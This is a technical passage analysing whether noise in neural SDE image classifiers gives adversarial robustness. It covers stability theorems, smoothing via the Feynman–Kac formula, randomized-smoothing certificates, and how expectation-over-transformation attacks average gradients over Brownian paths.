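On a typical path the gap shrinks to about a twentieth of its original size, but on about 15% of paths it grows. On one path in 390 it grows by a factor of more than 137, and these few paths account for half of the mean.

This gap between typical and average behaviour is well known in stability theory. *Moment* stability requires an average, such as the mean of $\|\eta\|^2$, to decay. *Long-Time Stability Analysis for Stochastic Evolution Equations with Multiplicative Noise* (2026) proves for its equations that moment exponential stability implies almost sure stability. The reverse can fail because rare, large fluctuations can keep the average from decaying even when individual paths decay. In *Stability for the stochastic heat equation with multiplicative noise via finite-dimensional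 feedback* (2026), multiplicative noise may destroy mean-square stability or induce almost sure stability, depending on its intensity and on the drift. Raising $\sigma$ in the toy equation has both kinds of effect, lowering the median and increasing the root mean square.

### Why averaging exposes the classifier to the mean

A classifier that followed one random path could benefit from the typical shrinkage, but the neural SDE classifier averages several runs. If it averages hidden features or raw class scores, which are linear in the final state, the effect of an altered input on its output is the average gap. In the toy equation, that average is $\eta_0e^t$ for every $\sigma$. Averaging over all paths therefore gives the same classifier as the neural ODE without noise, and the stabilising effect is lost.

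With a non-linear drift, this identity no longer holds, and noise can change the mean classifier, possibly by smoothing it. Almost sure stability neither implies nor rules out this separate mechanism.

An average over a few runs falls between the median and the mean. In the toy equation at $t=1$, the gap in a ten-run average ends up larger than it began at least 27% of the time, because a single run that grows more than tenfold lifts the whole average above its starting value. At greater depth, the paths that contribute most to the mean become too rare to show up in most samples. By $t=4$, half of the mean comes from about one path in 90 million, so an average over any practical number of runs will nearly always decay, even though the true mean grows like $e^t$. This probably explains the preprint's illustration, which averages multiple runs at $\sigma=2.8$ and shows the noise bringing $x_t$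 under control.

A defender can limit the damage by averaging class probabilities instead of scores. A probability lies between 0 and 1, so one extreme run out of ten can shift the average by at most 0.1. This protects against rare fluctuations, but the protection comes from the bounded output, not from the stability theorem.

### Shrinking the signal as well

So far the calculation has treated a small gap as a safe one. A classifier, though, has to tell inputs apart, and noise that shrinks the gap may shrink the differences it relies on. In the toy equation this happens exactly. Dividing the gap by the clean state gives

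$$\frac{\eta_t}{x_t}=\frac{\eta_0}{x_0}$$

on every path and at every depth. The paper does not draw this consequence, but it follows at once from the solution.

Suppose the class depends on the sign of the final state, and an attacker moves a clean input from 0.1 to −0.05. The clean state stays positive and the perturbed state stays negative, so the attack succeeds on every Brownian path at any noise level, including zero. The gap between the two states grows in the noise-free equation, but this does no extra harm because the signal grows at the same rate. The toy equation is therefore a poor illustration of both adversarial vulnerability and how noise could reduce it.

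A trained network can also undo a uniform change of scale, because its last layer can enlarge whatever the earlier layers have shrunk. *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs* reports a similar effect without noise, in a network trained to separate two interlocking crescents of points in the plane. Penalising growth over the whole depth during training lowered the growth rates by nearly the same amount almost everywhere, but the class boundary hardly moved because the final linear layer compensated. The paper's preferred method penalises growth only in the early part of the depth, the first fifth in this example, so that the later part can still separate the classes.

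The corollary has the same difficulty in a stronger form. It holds for *every* $\eta_0$, with no requirement that the two starting points be close together or belong to the same class. If $\sigma^2>2L$, the states for a photograph of a cat and a photograph of a truck also converge when they share a path, and at great enough depth the classifier gives both the same scores. A network that satisfied the condition and was deep enough to benefit fully from it would be useless. (The published corollary implies this directly, though Liu and colleagues don't present it as a drawback.)

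A classifier needs to shrink small differences within a class and preserve or enlarge those between classes. In *On Smoother Attributions using Neural Stochastic Differential Equations* (2021), Jha, Ewetz and colleagues note that classification normally calls for dynamics that magnify differences, which makes class boundaries easier to learn, and they describe a trade-off between this and robustness. In the crescent experiment, too, the largest growth rates lay along the boundary, where the network pushed the classes apart. The corollary can't represent this pattern because it has one Lipschitz constant for the entire state space. Lim and colleagues raise a related concern about sequences, where noise that stabilises a network may also impair its long-term memory.

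### Finite depth and finite steps

Almost sure stability describes the limit of infinite depth, but the prediction is made at a finite depth. The growth rates in *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs* cover only that finite depth. Liu and colleagues prove that a non-zero gap stays non-zero at every finite time, so a perturbation shrinks but does not disappear.

The gap can take a very long time to shrink. In the toy equation at $\sigma=1.5$, just above the threshold, the exponent is −0.125, so the theorem applies. But by $t=1$ the random term $\sigma B_t$ has a standard deviation of 1.5, twelve times the downward trend, and the gap has grown on 47% of paths. For the gap to have shrunk on 95% of paths, the depth would have to be about 390. With a step size of 0.1, that requires about 3,900 solver steps, compared with ten for a network of depth 1.

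Stronger noise makes perturbations decay sooner, but the solver's step size then matters. Higham, Mao and Yuan (2007), in *Almost Sure and Moment Exponential Stability in the Numerical Simulation*, begin with a non-linear SDE that is almost surely exponentially stable, although its Euler–Maruyama approximation fails to reproduce that stability at any non-zero step size. A stability proof for the equation therefore does not by itself establish that the network a computer runs is stable.

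The toy equation is a less extreme case, but discretizing it still changes its behavior noticeably. At $\sigma=2.8$ and $\Delta t=0.1$, each step multiplies the state by $1.1+0.885z$, where $z$ is a standard Gaussian draw. Over ten steps, the gap typically shrinks to 0.23 of its initial size (the geometric mean), compared with 0.054 for the exact equation. The multiplier is also negative about 11% of the time, so the ten-step network ends with the wrong sign in nearly half of its runs, even on an unaltered input, whereas the exact solution never changes sign. The average over all runs still has the right sign, but it would take about 150 runs to bring the standard error down to the size of the signal. These calculations show how destructive the illustration's noise level would be in a coarse solver, though they cover only a one-dimensional example, and a trained network could arrange its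 features to cope better.

Liu and colleagues warn that one cannot add very large noise to a network in training or testing, because it would "remove all useful features". Yet the corollary may require noise that large. If the drift has $L=10$, the condition requires $\sigma>4.47$, and with steps of 0.1 the noise added in one step has a standard deviation 1.4 times the size of the state. They report no Lipschitz constants for their trained classifiers, so there is no evidence that any of these classifiers met the condition.

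### The attacker's path and the classifier's path

The theorem compares the altered and clean images on the *same* Brownian path, but the attack and the prediction use different paths. In practice, the classifier never runs the clean image.

The comparison is still legitimate. The attacker has to choose the image before the classifier draws its noise, so $\eta_0$ is fixed by then. If the altered image ends close to where the clean image would have on nearly every path, it will receive the correct class nearly as often, provided the clean image isn't close to a class boundary. Sharing the path pairs up the possible outcomes, and a small gap under this pairing means the two images have similar output distributions.

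But the pairing hides the randomness of each prediction. In the toy equation with $\sigma=2.8$, two independent runs of an *unaltered* input differ by more than a factor of 14 half the time at $t=1$. This variation is present even when $\eta$ is zero, so no stability result for $\eta$ reduces it. The theorem also cannot explain any robustness that arises because the attacker and the classifier used different draws.

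For multiplicative noise, Oh and colleagues keep the condition $\sigma^2>2L$ and carry the almost sure decay rate of individual paths over to a bound on the Wasserstein distance between output distributions. This is the smallest average distance between outcomes over all ways of pairing the two distributions, and it is at least the distance between their means. In the toy equation, the mean can grow while almost every path decays, so the almost sure rate cannot establish the Wasserstein bound by itself. A proof would need to control the rare large fluctuations separately.

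### Noise outside the corollary

The corollary covers only noise in which a single random factor scales all hidden units together, but the noisy layers described earlier give each unit its own noise. The table applies the squared length $V=\|\eta\|^2$, the function used in the published proof, to each form of noise. Only the first row is a published result, and the others are direct calculations.

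| Noise | $c_2$ | $c_3$ | Does $\|\eta\|^2$ prove stability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative, one shared factor | $2L+\sigma^2$ | $4\sigma^2$ | yes, if $\sigma^2>2L$ |
| Multiplicative, independent for each of $n\ge2$ units | $2L+\sigma^2$ | $4\sigma^2/n$ | never |
| Additive | $2L$ | $0$ | no |
| Dropout-style | $2L+\sigma^2L^2$ | $0$ in general | no |

Additive noise is the simplest case. Its size does not depend on the hidden state, so both runs receive identical shocks and $G_\Delta=0$. The noise then affects the gap only by moving the state to places where the drift may behave differently. With a linear drift it has no effect on the gap, which grows exactly as it would in the neural ODE. Oh and colleagues prove a robustness result for additive noise, but only with the inward-pulling drift mentioned earlier. Their bound also shrinks with depth for any two input distributions, so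 inputs of different classes become harder to tell apart here too.

With independent multiplicative noise, each unit's gap $\eta_i$ receives its own shock of size $\sigma\eta_i$. Then

$$\|V_\eta G_\Delta\|^2 = 4\sigma^2\sum_i \eta_i^4 \ \ge\ \frac{4\sigma^2}{n}\|\eta\|^4,$$

with equality when the gap is spread evenly over the units. This gives $c_3=4\sigma^2/n$. Stability requires $c_3>2c_2$, or

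$$\frac{4\sigma^2}{n} > 4L+2\sigma^2 .$$

With two units the left-hand side is $2\sigma^2$, which cannot exceed $2\sigma^2+4L$. With more units it falls further short. Increasing $\sigma$ never helps, so this function cannot certify stability for any layer with more than one unit.

A different Lyapunov function might succeed. If the units don't interact and each follows the toy equation, each gap dies out once $\sigma^2>2$, even though the squared length can't prove it. Björnsson and Hafstein, in *Lyapunov Functions for Almost Sure Exponential Stability*, generalise Mao's conditions, which may make such proofs easier. But units in a trained network do interact, and the difficulty is more than a defect of one proof. Applying Itô's formula to $\log\|\eta\|$ shows that independent noise contributes

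$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}-\sigma^2 q, \qquad q=\frac{\sum_i\eta_i^4}{\|\eta\|^4},$$

to the gap's growth rate. The number $q$ measures concentration. It is 1 when a single unit carries the entire gap and $1/n$ when all units carry equal parts. In the first case noise lowers the growth rate by $\sigma^2/2$, as in the corollary. In the second, with 100 units, it *raises* the rate by $0.49\sigma^2$. Independent shocks to many units average out, so the overall length follows the root mean square instead of the median, and the root mean square grows.

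Which case is closer to reality depends on the drift. When units evolve separately, most of the gap tends to end up in a few of them, which favours stability. Convolutional layers mix neighbouring values and may keep spreading the gap out. The amount of noise alone is not enough to tell which case applies. Lim and colleagues bound the exponent using upper and lower limits on the Frobenius norm of $G_\Delta$, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For independent multiplicative noise that norm is $\sigma\|\eta\|$ however the gap is distributed, so the condition can't distinguish the stabilising case from the destabilising one. *Moment instabilities in multidimensional systems with noise* describes how multiplicative noise can also cause fluctuations large enough to push a system out of the region where a linear stability analysis holds.

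Dropout-style noise matters most in practice because it did better than multiplicative noise under attack in the 2019 experiments. Its diffusion is $\sigma$ times the drift, so the noise acting on the gap is proportional to $f_\Delta$. A Lipschitz constant limits how large $f_\Delta$ can be but not how small. Where the drift has the same value at both states, the gap receives no noise, and Mao's third condition fails for any $c_3>0$.

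The threshold looks different even in the favourable case of a single unit with drift $f=Lh$. The exponent is then $L-\sigma^2L^2/2$, so stability requires $\sigma^2>2/L$. The original dropout formula has $\sigma^2=(1-p)/p$, where $p$ is the probability of keeping a unit. With $L=1$ and the common $p=0.5$, the exponent is +0.5 and the gap grows. Stability would require keeping fewer than a third of the units.

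### What the hidden-state plots add

The best evidence for the stability argument is the hidden-state plot from the first section, in which noise slowed the growth of the adversarial gap. Liu and colleagues made the plot because they knew the toy equation might not carry over to networks, where the noise has to stay moderate. If the result holds beyond the example they plotted, noisy networks are less sensitive to at least some perturbations, and the theory could be right about that effect even if it fails to explain it.

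The plot doesn't confirm the theorem, though. The network used dropout-style noise, which the corollary doesn't cover, and the gap grew more slowly instead of shrinking to zero. A simpler explanation is that training with noise produced a less sensitive drift, and the attack may also have been weakened. Liu and colleagues don't say whether the two runs shared a Brownian path. If they didn't, part of the plotted gap is noise that would appear without any attack.

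The plot would be more informative with a second curve showing the gap between clean images of different classes, measured on the same paths. If noise slowed the growth of both gaps equally, it would have changed only the scale, as in the toy equation. If it slowed the growth of the adversarial gap but not the gap between classes, the network would have gained the kind of stability a classifier needs.

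## Averaging over noise paths as smoothing of the classifier

The stability theorem applies to one noise path at a time, but the classifier averages over many. Wang and colleagues based their argument for noise on this averaging, using partial differential equations.

### From a residual network to a diffusion equation

In their notation, which this section follows, $x(t)$ is the hidden state, $F$ is the drift and $f$ is the final layer, which turns the end state $x(1)$ into class probabilities. Without noise, $dx/dt = F(x,t)$. Let $u(x,t)$ be the output that the network will eventually give if its state at depth $t$ is $x$. This output stays the same as the state moves along its trajectory, so the chain rule gives a transport equation:

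$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + F\cdot\nabla u = 0, \qquad u(x,1) = f(x).$$

The designer knows $u$ at depth 1, and the classifier is $u$ at depth 0. Transport moves the values of $f$ without blending them. If two trajectories start close together and end far apart, $u(x,0)$ can change abruptly between their starting points. Wang and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to this kind of irregularity.

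With additive noise the state follows $dx = F\,dt + \sigma\,dB$. Itô's formula then gives

$$du = \Big(\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + F\cdot\nabla u + \tfrac12\sigma^2\Delta u\Big)dt + \sigma\,\nabla u\cdot dB,$$

where $\Delta u$ is the sum of the second derivatives of $u$. Now choose $u$ so that the bracket is zero and $u(x,1)=f(x)$ as before. Only the noise term remains, and it has mean zero, so the average of $u$ at depth 1 equals its value at depth 0:

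$$u(x,0) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,f(x(1)) \mid x(0)=x\,].$$

This is the Feynman–Kac formula. The new term, $\tfrac12\sigma^2\Delta u$, evens out sharp differences in $u$, as it does for temperature in the heat equation. Nobody can solve such an equation on a grid with thousands of dimensions, but averaging the outputs of a noisy network estimates its solution at one image.

Wang and colleagues illustrated the effect on a unit square with a random drift and a random final layer. The solution became visibly smoother as $\sigma$ rose from 0 to 0.01 and then to 0.1. They warned that a smoother classifier may be less accurate on clean data.

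### What smoothing does to a class boundary

The simplest case has one dimension and no drift. Let $f$ be a hard step, with value 0 for negative $x$ and 1 for positive $x$. The end state is $x$ plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, so

$$u(x,0) = \Phi(x/\sigma), \qquad \frac{\partial u}{\partial x}(x,0) \le \frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}},$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. Averaging has turned a vertical jump into an S-shaped curve. Its steepest slope is about 4.0 for $\sigma = 0.1$ and 0.8 for $\sigma = 0.5$.

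Averaging doesn't make the classifier any harder to fool. The average passes one half at $x=0$, where the step was, so an attacker still has to move an input at $x=0.05$ by 0.05 to change its class. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) prove more generally that, for any two-class linear classifier, adding Gaussian noise to the input and taking the most likely class gives the same classifier.

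Smoothing helps when the boundary is irregular. Suppose the step function also has a sliver of the wrong class, 0.02 wide and centred at $x = 0.3$. Without noise, an attacker near 0.3 needs to move the input by only about 0.01. With $\sigma = 0.1$, only about 8% of the noisy end states fall in the sliver even when $x$ is at its centre. The average there is 0.92, so the averaged classifier predicts the correct class throughout the sliver. Averaging can therefore remove adversarial examples that lie in thin pockets, but it may not help if a broad region of the wrong class comes close to the image.

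### How much the theorems guarantee

Wang and colleagues give two theorems. The first, from a textbook on parabolic equations, limits how far the output can move when the input moves by $\delta$:

$$|u(x+\delta,0)-u(x,0)| \le C\Big(\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big)^{\alpha} \qquad\text{for } 0<\sigma\le1.$$

The constants $C$ and $\alpha$ are positive, and $C$ depends on the dimension, the size of $f$ and the size of the drift. Neither constant is given a value. Even with $C=\alpha=1$, the right-hand side at $\sigma=0.1$ exceeds 1 for any change longer than 0.1. The bound is uninformative for such changes, because a class probability cannot move by more than 1.

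The second theorem bounds the gradient. It concerns an equation that runs forward from a starting function $u_0$, which here plays the part of the final layer:

$$\|\nabla u(x,1)\|_\infty \le e^{-\sigma^2}\,e^{\gamma}\,\big(\|u_0\|_\infty+\|\nabla u_0\|_\infty\big).$$

The number $\gamma$ measures how quickly the drift can steepen the function. The experiments use $\sigma = 0.1$, which makes $e^{-\sigma^2}$ equal to 0.990, so the noise lowers the bound by about 1%. A drift with $\gamma = 5$ raises the bound by a factor of 148.

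The proof also mistakenly uses $\sigma^2\Delta u$ for the diffusion term, which is $\tfrac12\sigma^2\Delta u$ in the theorem. With the correct term, the factor is $e^{-\sigma^2/2}$, a reduction of about 0.5%. The argument further requires $\gamma \ge \sigma^2$, so the combined factor $e^{\gamma-\sigma^2}$ is never below 1. The theorem therefore cannot show that noise makes the classifier flatter than its final layer.

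The bound is weak because it depends on $\nabla u_0$. For a hard step that gradient is infinite, although the smoothed curve above has a perfectly finite slope. The Bismut–Elworthy–Li formula, a standard tool of stochastic analysis, avoids the problem because it contains no derivative of $f$. For a direction $v$ of length 1,

$$\nabla u(x,0)\cdot v = \frac1\sigma\,\mathbb{E}\Big[f(x(1))\int_0^1 a(t)\,(J_t v)\cdot dB_t\Big].$$

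Here $J_t v$ is the rate at which the state at depth $t$ moves when the input moves along $v$ on the same path, and $a(t)$ is any weighting over depth that integrates to 1. The integral has mean zero, so subtracting ½ from $f$ changes nothing and leaves a quantity no larger than ½. If the drift has Lipschitz constant $L$, then $\|J_t v\|\le e^{Lt}$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\|\nabla u(x,0)\| \le \frac{1}{2\sigma}\Big(\int_0^1 a(t)^2e^{2Lt}\,dt\Big)^{1/2}.$$

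Equal weights, $a(t)=1$, give a bound that grows exponentially with $L$. The best choice puts more weight on the early noise, before the drift has magnified the gap, and gives

$$\|\nabla u(x,0)\| \le \frac{\kappa}{2\sigma}, \qquad \kappa = \sqrt{\frac{2L}{1-e^{-2L}}}.$$

The table shows both bounds for $\sigma=0.1$. These are direct calculations from the formula.

| Lipschitz constant $L$ | Slope bound, equal weights | Slope bound, best weights |
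|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 8.9 | 7.6 |
| 5 | 235 | 15.8 |
| 10 | 24,600 | 22.4 |

With a linear drift and a hard step as the final layer, the true slope reaches 80% of the better bound, so that bound can be lowered by at most 20% without further assumptions. A large Lipschitz constant $L$ cancels the benefit of the noise, because quadrupling an already large $L$ doubles the bound, as halving $\sigma$ would. At $L=5$ the bound allows a class probability to fall from 0.9 to 0.5 over a distance of 0.025, a twentieth of the $\ell_2$ attack limit of 0.5. With a weak drift, noise may not be needed. If $L=1$ and the final layer has slope at most 1, a neural ODE's slope cannot exceed $e^1 \approx 2.7$, which is below the noisy network's bound of 7.6.

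The trained networks also differ from the equation. Wang and colleagues add noise to each block without the factor $\sqrt{\Delta t}$ that an Euler–Maruyama step requires. A 20-layer residual network has nine blocks, and if each adds noise of standard deviation 0.1, the matching equation has $\sigma = 0.1\sqrt9 = 0.3$. The factor in their gradient theorem then lowers the bound by about 9%, instead of the 1% that $\sigma = 0.1$ would give. They set the noise in proportion to the spread of each block's output, so it isn't constant. They also treat all the states as points in one space, although the network changes the states' dimensions.

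In the noisy layers of Liu and colleagues, each unit $i$ has its own diffusion $G_i$, so the second-order term is $\tfrac12\sum_i G_i^2\,\partial^2u/\partial x_i^2$. With multiplicative or dropout-style noise, $G_i$ can be zero. The noise then does no smoothing in that unit's direction, and the Bismut–Elworthy–Li formula no longer applies because it divides by the diffusion. The slope bounds above therefore cover only additive noise.

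### Randomized smoothing

Adding the noise to the input image makes the mathematics much easier, because no drift acts before the noise does. In randomized smoothing, a base classifier $f$ outputs a class, and the smoothed classifier returns the class that $f$ gives most often on noisy copies of the image:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\ \mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\epsilon)=c\big), \qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I).$$

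If the most likely class has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up has $p_B$, Cohen and colleagues prove that $g$ gives the same answer for every image within the $\ell_2$ radius

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

This is a certificate that no attack can alter the predicted class with a change to the image shorter than $R$. For $p_A=0.9$, $p_B=0.1$ and $\sigma=0.5$, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)=1.28$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.1)=-1.28$, so $R = 0.25\times2.56 = 0.64$.

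The proof looks for the worst base classifier that fits the observed probabilities. With two classes, this turns out to be one with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. Against that classifier, a change $\delta$ lowers the top probability to

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\|\delta\|_2/\sigma\big).$$

In the example, a change of length 0.5 leaves the top class with a probability of at least 0.61, and at length 0.64 the guarantee falls to one half. In the worst case, the probability follows the same S-shaped curve as in the one-dimensional example. This also makes the radius tight, since $p_A$ and $p_B$ alone are not enough to certify a larger one. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) uses the same lower bound and a matching upper bound, and notes that both hold for any model architecture.

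The radius has to be computed from sampled estimates of the probabilities. Cohen and colleagues draw 100 noisy copies to guess the top class, then 100,000 more to compute a lower confidence limit on $p_A$. They subtract that limit from 1 to get an upper limit on $p_B$, and accept a 0.1% risk of certifying too large a radius. On CIFAR-10 this took 15 seconds per image. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, takes more than 1,500 GPU-hours.

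Ten runs may be enough to classify an ordinary image, but they are far too few to certify it. If all $n$ noisy copies receive the same class, the largest certifiable radius at this level of risk is $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(0.001^{1/n})$. That is about $3.8\sigma$ for 100,000 copies, $1.5\sigma$ for 100, and only $0.003\sigma$ for ten.

The certificate also uses $\ell_2$ distance, whereas the usual CIFAR-10 attack uses $\ell_\infty$. An $\ell_2$ radius of 0.64 covers every $\ell_\infty$ change of up to about 2.9/255. Covering the attack's full 8/255 at $\sigma=0.5$ would require a top-class probability of about 0.9998.

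The base function $f$ may be random, so it could be a neural SDE. The certificate would then come entirely from the noise added to the image, and the noise inside the SDE would help only if it made the predictions on noisy images more consistent.

### Certificates for noise inside the network

When the noise enters at a hidden layer, the layers before it may enlarge an attacker's change before the noise is added. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018) were the first to handle this case, in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*. They split the network into $g$, the layers before the noise, and $h$, the layers after it. The sensitivity of $g$, written $\Delta_g$ here, is its Lipschitz constant in the $\ell_2$ distance.

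Their method borrows from differential privacy, which adds noise to a computation so that one person's data has little effect on the result. Here pixels take the place of people. Nothing $h$ does afterwards can weaken the guarantee, provided no skip connection bypasses the noise.

The formula of Cohen and colleagues extends to this case. It certifies $h$ against any shift of its input shorter than $R$, and an image change shorter than $R/\Delta_g$ shifts that input by less than $R$. With $\Delta_g=5$, the certified radius shrinks from 0.64 to 0.13.

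Lecuyer and colleagues recommend adding the noise early in the network, because the bounds on the sensitivity $\Delta_g$ loosen with more layers. They also found that unconstrained training increases the sensitivity, so they reset it to a fixed value after every update. Training can similarly shrink a neural SDE's additive noise relative to its hidden states.

The certificate also needs a confidence interval, because it applies to the average over all noise draws and the defender sees only a sample. For ten classes at 95% confidence, the simplest interval used by Lecuyer and colleagues is ±0.10 with 300 runs. With ten runs it is ±0.55, which is too wide to be useful for scores between 0 and 1.

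Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization*, proved that if the noise enters at layer $i$, the guarantee depends only on the sensitivity of the first $i$ layers. They also bounded the accuracy that any attack can remove, including one that averages gradients. But the bound is loose. If a classifier gives one class on 90% of its draws and another on the other 10%, the bound allows accuracy to fall by 28 percentage points even when the attack size is zero.

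*On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (2021) gives a better result for the averaged prediction. If an attack can change the probability of any set of outputs by at most $\epsilon$, the top class is safe when its probability leads the runner-up's by at least $2\epsilon$. The next table compares the resulting radii for $p_A=0.9$, $p_B=0.1$, $\sigma=0.5$ and $\Delta_g=1$, calculated from the published conditions and the standard formula for the overlap of two Gaussians.

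| Basis of the certificate | $\ell_2$ radius |
|---|---|
| Differential privacy (Lecuyer and colleagues) | 0.20 |
| Lead of the top class over the runner-up | 0.52 |
| Worst-case classifier (Cohen and colleagues) | 0.64 |

Recent work on hidden-layer noise has certified only small radii. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers*, add noise just after the first linear layer of an image classifier and keep that layer's sensitivity at 1. On CIFAR-10, one of their networks certifies 77% of test images at radius zero and 64% at radius 0.03. When they moved the noise to after the first attention block, accuracy on a set of house-number photographs stayed at its noise-free level however much noise they added. Training had compensated for the noise, and without a sensitivity bound no radius could be certified. Someone looking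 only at accuracy might well have concluded that the network had learned to tolerate noise.

None of these hidden-layer certificates is tight. They cover every hidden shift of a given length, including shifts that no change to the image could produce, and they use an upper bound in place of the true sensitivity. None of these works derives a certificate for a neural SDE classifier.

For additive noise, one can derive a certificate for the exact equation. Cohen and colleagues point out that, for noise on the input, $\Phi^{-1}$ of the averaged output changes by at most $1/\sigma$ per unit of distance. Applying the method of Wang and colleagues' gradient proof to $\Phi^{-1}(u)$ shows that the drift raises this limit to $\kappa/\sigma$, with the same $\kappa$ as before. If the layers before the SDE have sensitivity $\Delta_g$, the radius is

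$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2\,\kappa\,\Delta_g}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

With $L=5$ and $\Delta_g=1$, the 0.64 in the earlier example falls to 0.20. Computing a radius for Liu and colleagues' classifiers would require proven upper bounds on $L$ and on the sensitivity of the convolutional block, as well as a version of the result for the coarse solver steps that the network actually takes.

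Classifiers with multiplicative or dropout-style noise are harder to certify, because the size of the noise depends on the state, which an attack changes. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) proves that smoothing with an input-dependent noise level remains valid if the level is constant throughout the certified region. Multiplicative and dropout-style noise generally varies from one state to the next, so the result doesn't apply.

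Neural ODE classifiers can be certified without noise. *FI-ODE* (2022) does this by training them with a Lyapunov function and restricting their Lipschitz constants. This directly controls the growth of input perturbations, which noise is meant to counteract.

### The mean classifier

All these guarantees concern the average over noise. Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020), in *Stochastic Security*, define it for a classifier $f$ that receives a randomly transformed input $T(x)$:

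$$F_{\text{mean}}(x) = \mathbb{E}\,[f(T(x))].$$

For a neural SDE, $T(x)$ is the end state $x(1)$, and $F_{\text{mean}}(x)$ is the Feynman–Kac average $u(x,0)$. The transformation is random, but $F_{\text{mean}}$ is deterministic because an expectation has one value for each image.

The definition of the smoothed classifier depends on what is averaged. Wang and colleagues average class probabilities in their theory, Hill and colleagues average the raw scores, and Cohen and colleagues count votes. These methods can select different classes. Suppose a two-class network gives class A a probability of 0.55 on 60% of paths and 0.05 on the other 40%. Class A wins the vote, but its mean probability is 0.35, so averaging probabilities selects class B. Anyone who attacks or certifies a noisy network should use the same average as its defender.

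With additive noise, $F_{\text{mean}}$ is smooth even if the final layer makes hard decisions. If the network is differentiable, averaging gradients over paths gives the gradient of the mean, as in training. An attacker with enough paths can thus obtain the gradient of a fixed function, which Hill and colleagues describe as the target of such an attack. Further averaging improves the attacker's estimate but does not change the function. If $F_{\text{mean}}$ correctly classifies every image within the size limit, better gradients cannot produce an adversarial example against it.

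Smoothing may also help the attacker, because any adversarial examples that remain after averaging are easier to find when the function is smooth and its gradient is reliable. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that their noise alone left many such examples. When they trained the noisy networks only on unmodified images, accuracy under a 20-step attack was at most 0.03%. The robustness they report depends on adversarial training, which their theory has no term for.

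## How an attacker averages gradients over Brownian paths

When PGD attacks a neural SDE, the gradient it follows changes with each Brownian path. Athalye and colleagues handle such gradients with expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages them over noise draws. EOT began as an attack on classifiers whose input image is randomly transformed, but it works for any source of randomness, including a Brownian path.

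### The attack step by step

Let $F(x,B)$ be the class scores that the network gives image $x$ along Brownian path $B$. The attack on a neural SDE then runs as follows:

1. Choose a random starting image within the size limit around the clean one.
2. Draw $m$ independent Brownian paths $B_1,\dots,B_m$.
3. Run the network on the current image $x^k$ along each path, with the defender's own solver and step size.
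4. Hold each path fixed and backpropagate from the loss to the image, which gives $m$ gradients.
5. Average the gradients, take a signed step and project back inside the limit:

$$\hat g = \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \nabla_x L\big(F(x^k,B_i),y\big), \qquad x^{k+1} = \Pi\big(x^k+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\hat g\big).$$

6. Return to step 2 with new paths until the steps run out.
7. Measure accuracy on the final image with further paths that the attack has not used.

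With $m=1$ this is plain PGD on a noisy network. With 100 steps and 100 paths per step it takes 10,000 gradients per image.

The attacker has to average the gradients over paths before taking the sign. Suppose the gradient for one pixel is +1 on 90% of paths and −20 on the other 10%. The mean is −1.1, so the attacker should lower the pixel, but an attacker who averaged the signs would get +0.8 and raise it. Gradients this skewed are plausible under multiplicative noise, where a few paths magnify a small change in the input far more than the rest.

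The gradients along each path should also be exact. In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) attacked a classifier that applies random transformations to its input. Both attacks used EOT, but accuracy fell from 87% to 26% with exact gradients and only to 65% when learned approximations replaced most of them. For a neural SDE, this result favours backpropagation through the solver over an adjoint method with numerical errors. Fixed solver steps are also preferable because adaptive steps can mask gradients, as Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020) found for neural ODEs in *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*.

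The same attack works if the noise is on the weights, because each path then fixes a complete set of weights. *Comment on Adv-BNN* (Zimmermann, 2019) argues that, against an adversarially trained Bayesian network, averaging gradients over several noise vectors gives a more stable and efficient attack than the one the network's designers used.

### Why the average gradient is the right one

EOT relies on the same exchange of gradient and expectation as training does, but with respect to the image:

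$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_B\big[L(F(x,B),y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_B\big[\nabla_x L(F(x,B),y)\big].$$

The attacker wants the left-hand side and can estimate it by sampling the right-hand side. Athalye and colleagues use the identity without listing conditions, but it doesn't hold for every random function.

A derivative is the limit of a ratio, the change in the loss divided by the change in the image. The limit can move inside the average if one random quantity with a finite mean bounds all these ratios. Smooth drift and diffusion with bounded derivatives provide such a bound. Let $L_f$ and $L_G$ be their Lipschitz constants. On a shared path, one Euler–Maruyama step multiplies the gap between two hidden states by at most

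$$1 + L_f\,\Delta t + L_G\sqrt{\Delta t}\;\|z\|,$$

where $\|z\|$ is the length of the vector of Gaussian draws. That length has a finite mean, and the draws at different steps are independent, so the product over all steps also has a finite mean. The layers outside the SDE multiply the gap by a constant at most, and cross-entropy, the usual training loss, changes by at most $\sqrt2$ times the change in the scores. The exchange is therefore valid for the network that the computer runs. It also holds in the continuous limit, where the mean square of the sensitivity grows at most like $e^{(2L_f+L_G^2)T}$.

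ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, have a kink at zero, so they are not smooth. The bound still holds for them, and so does the exchange, as long as almost no path lands exactly on a kink.

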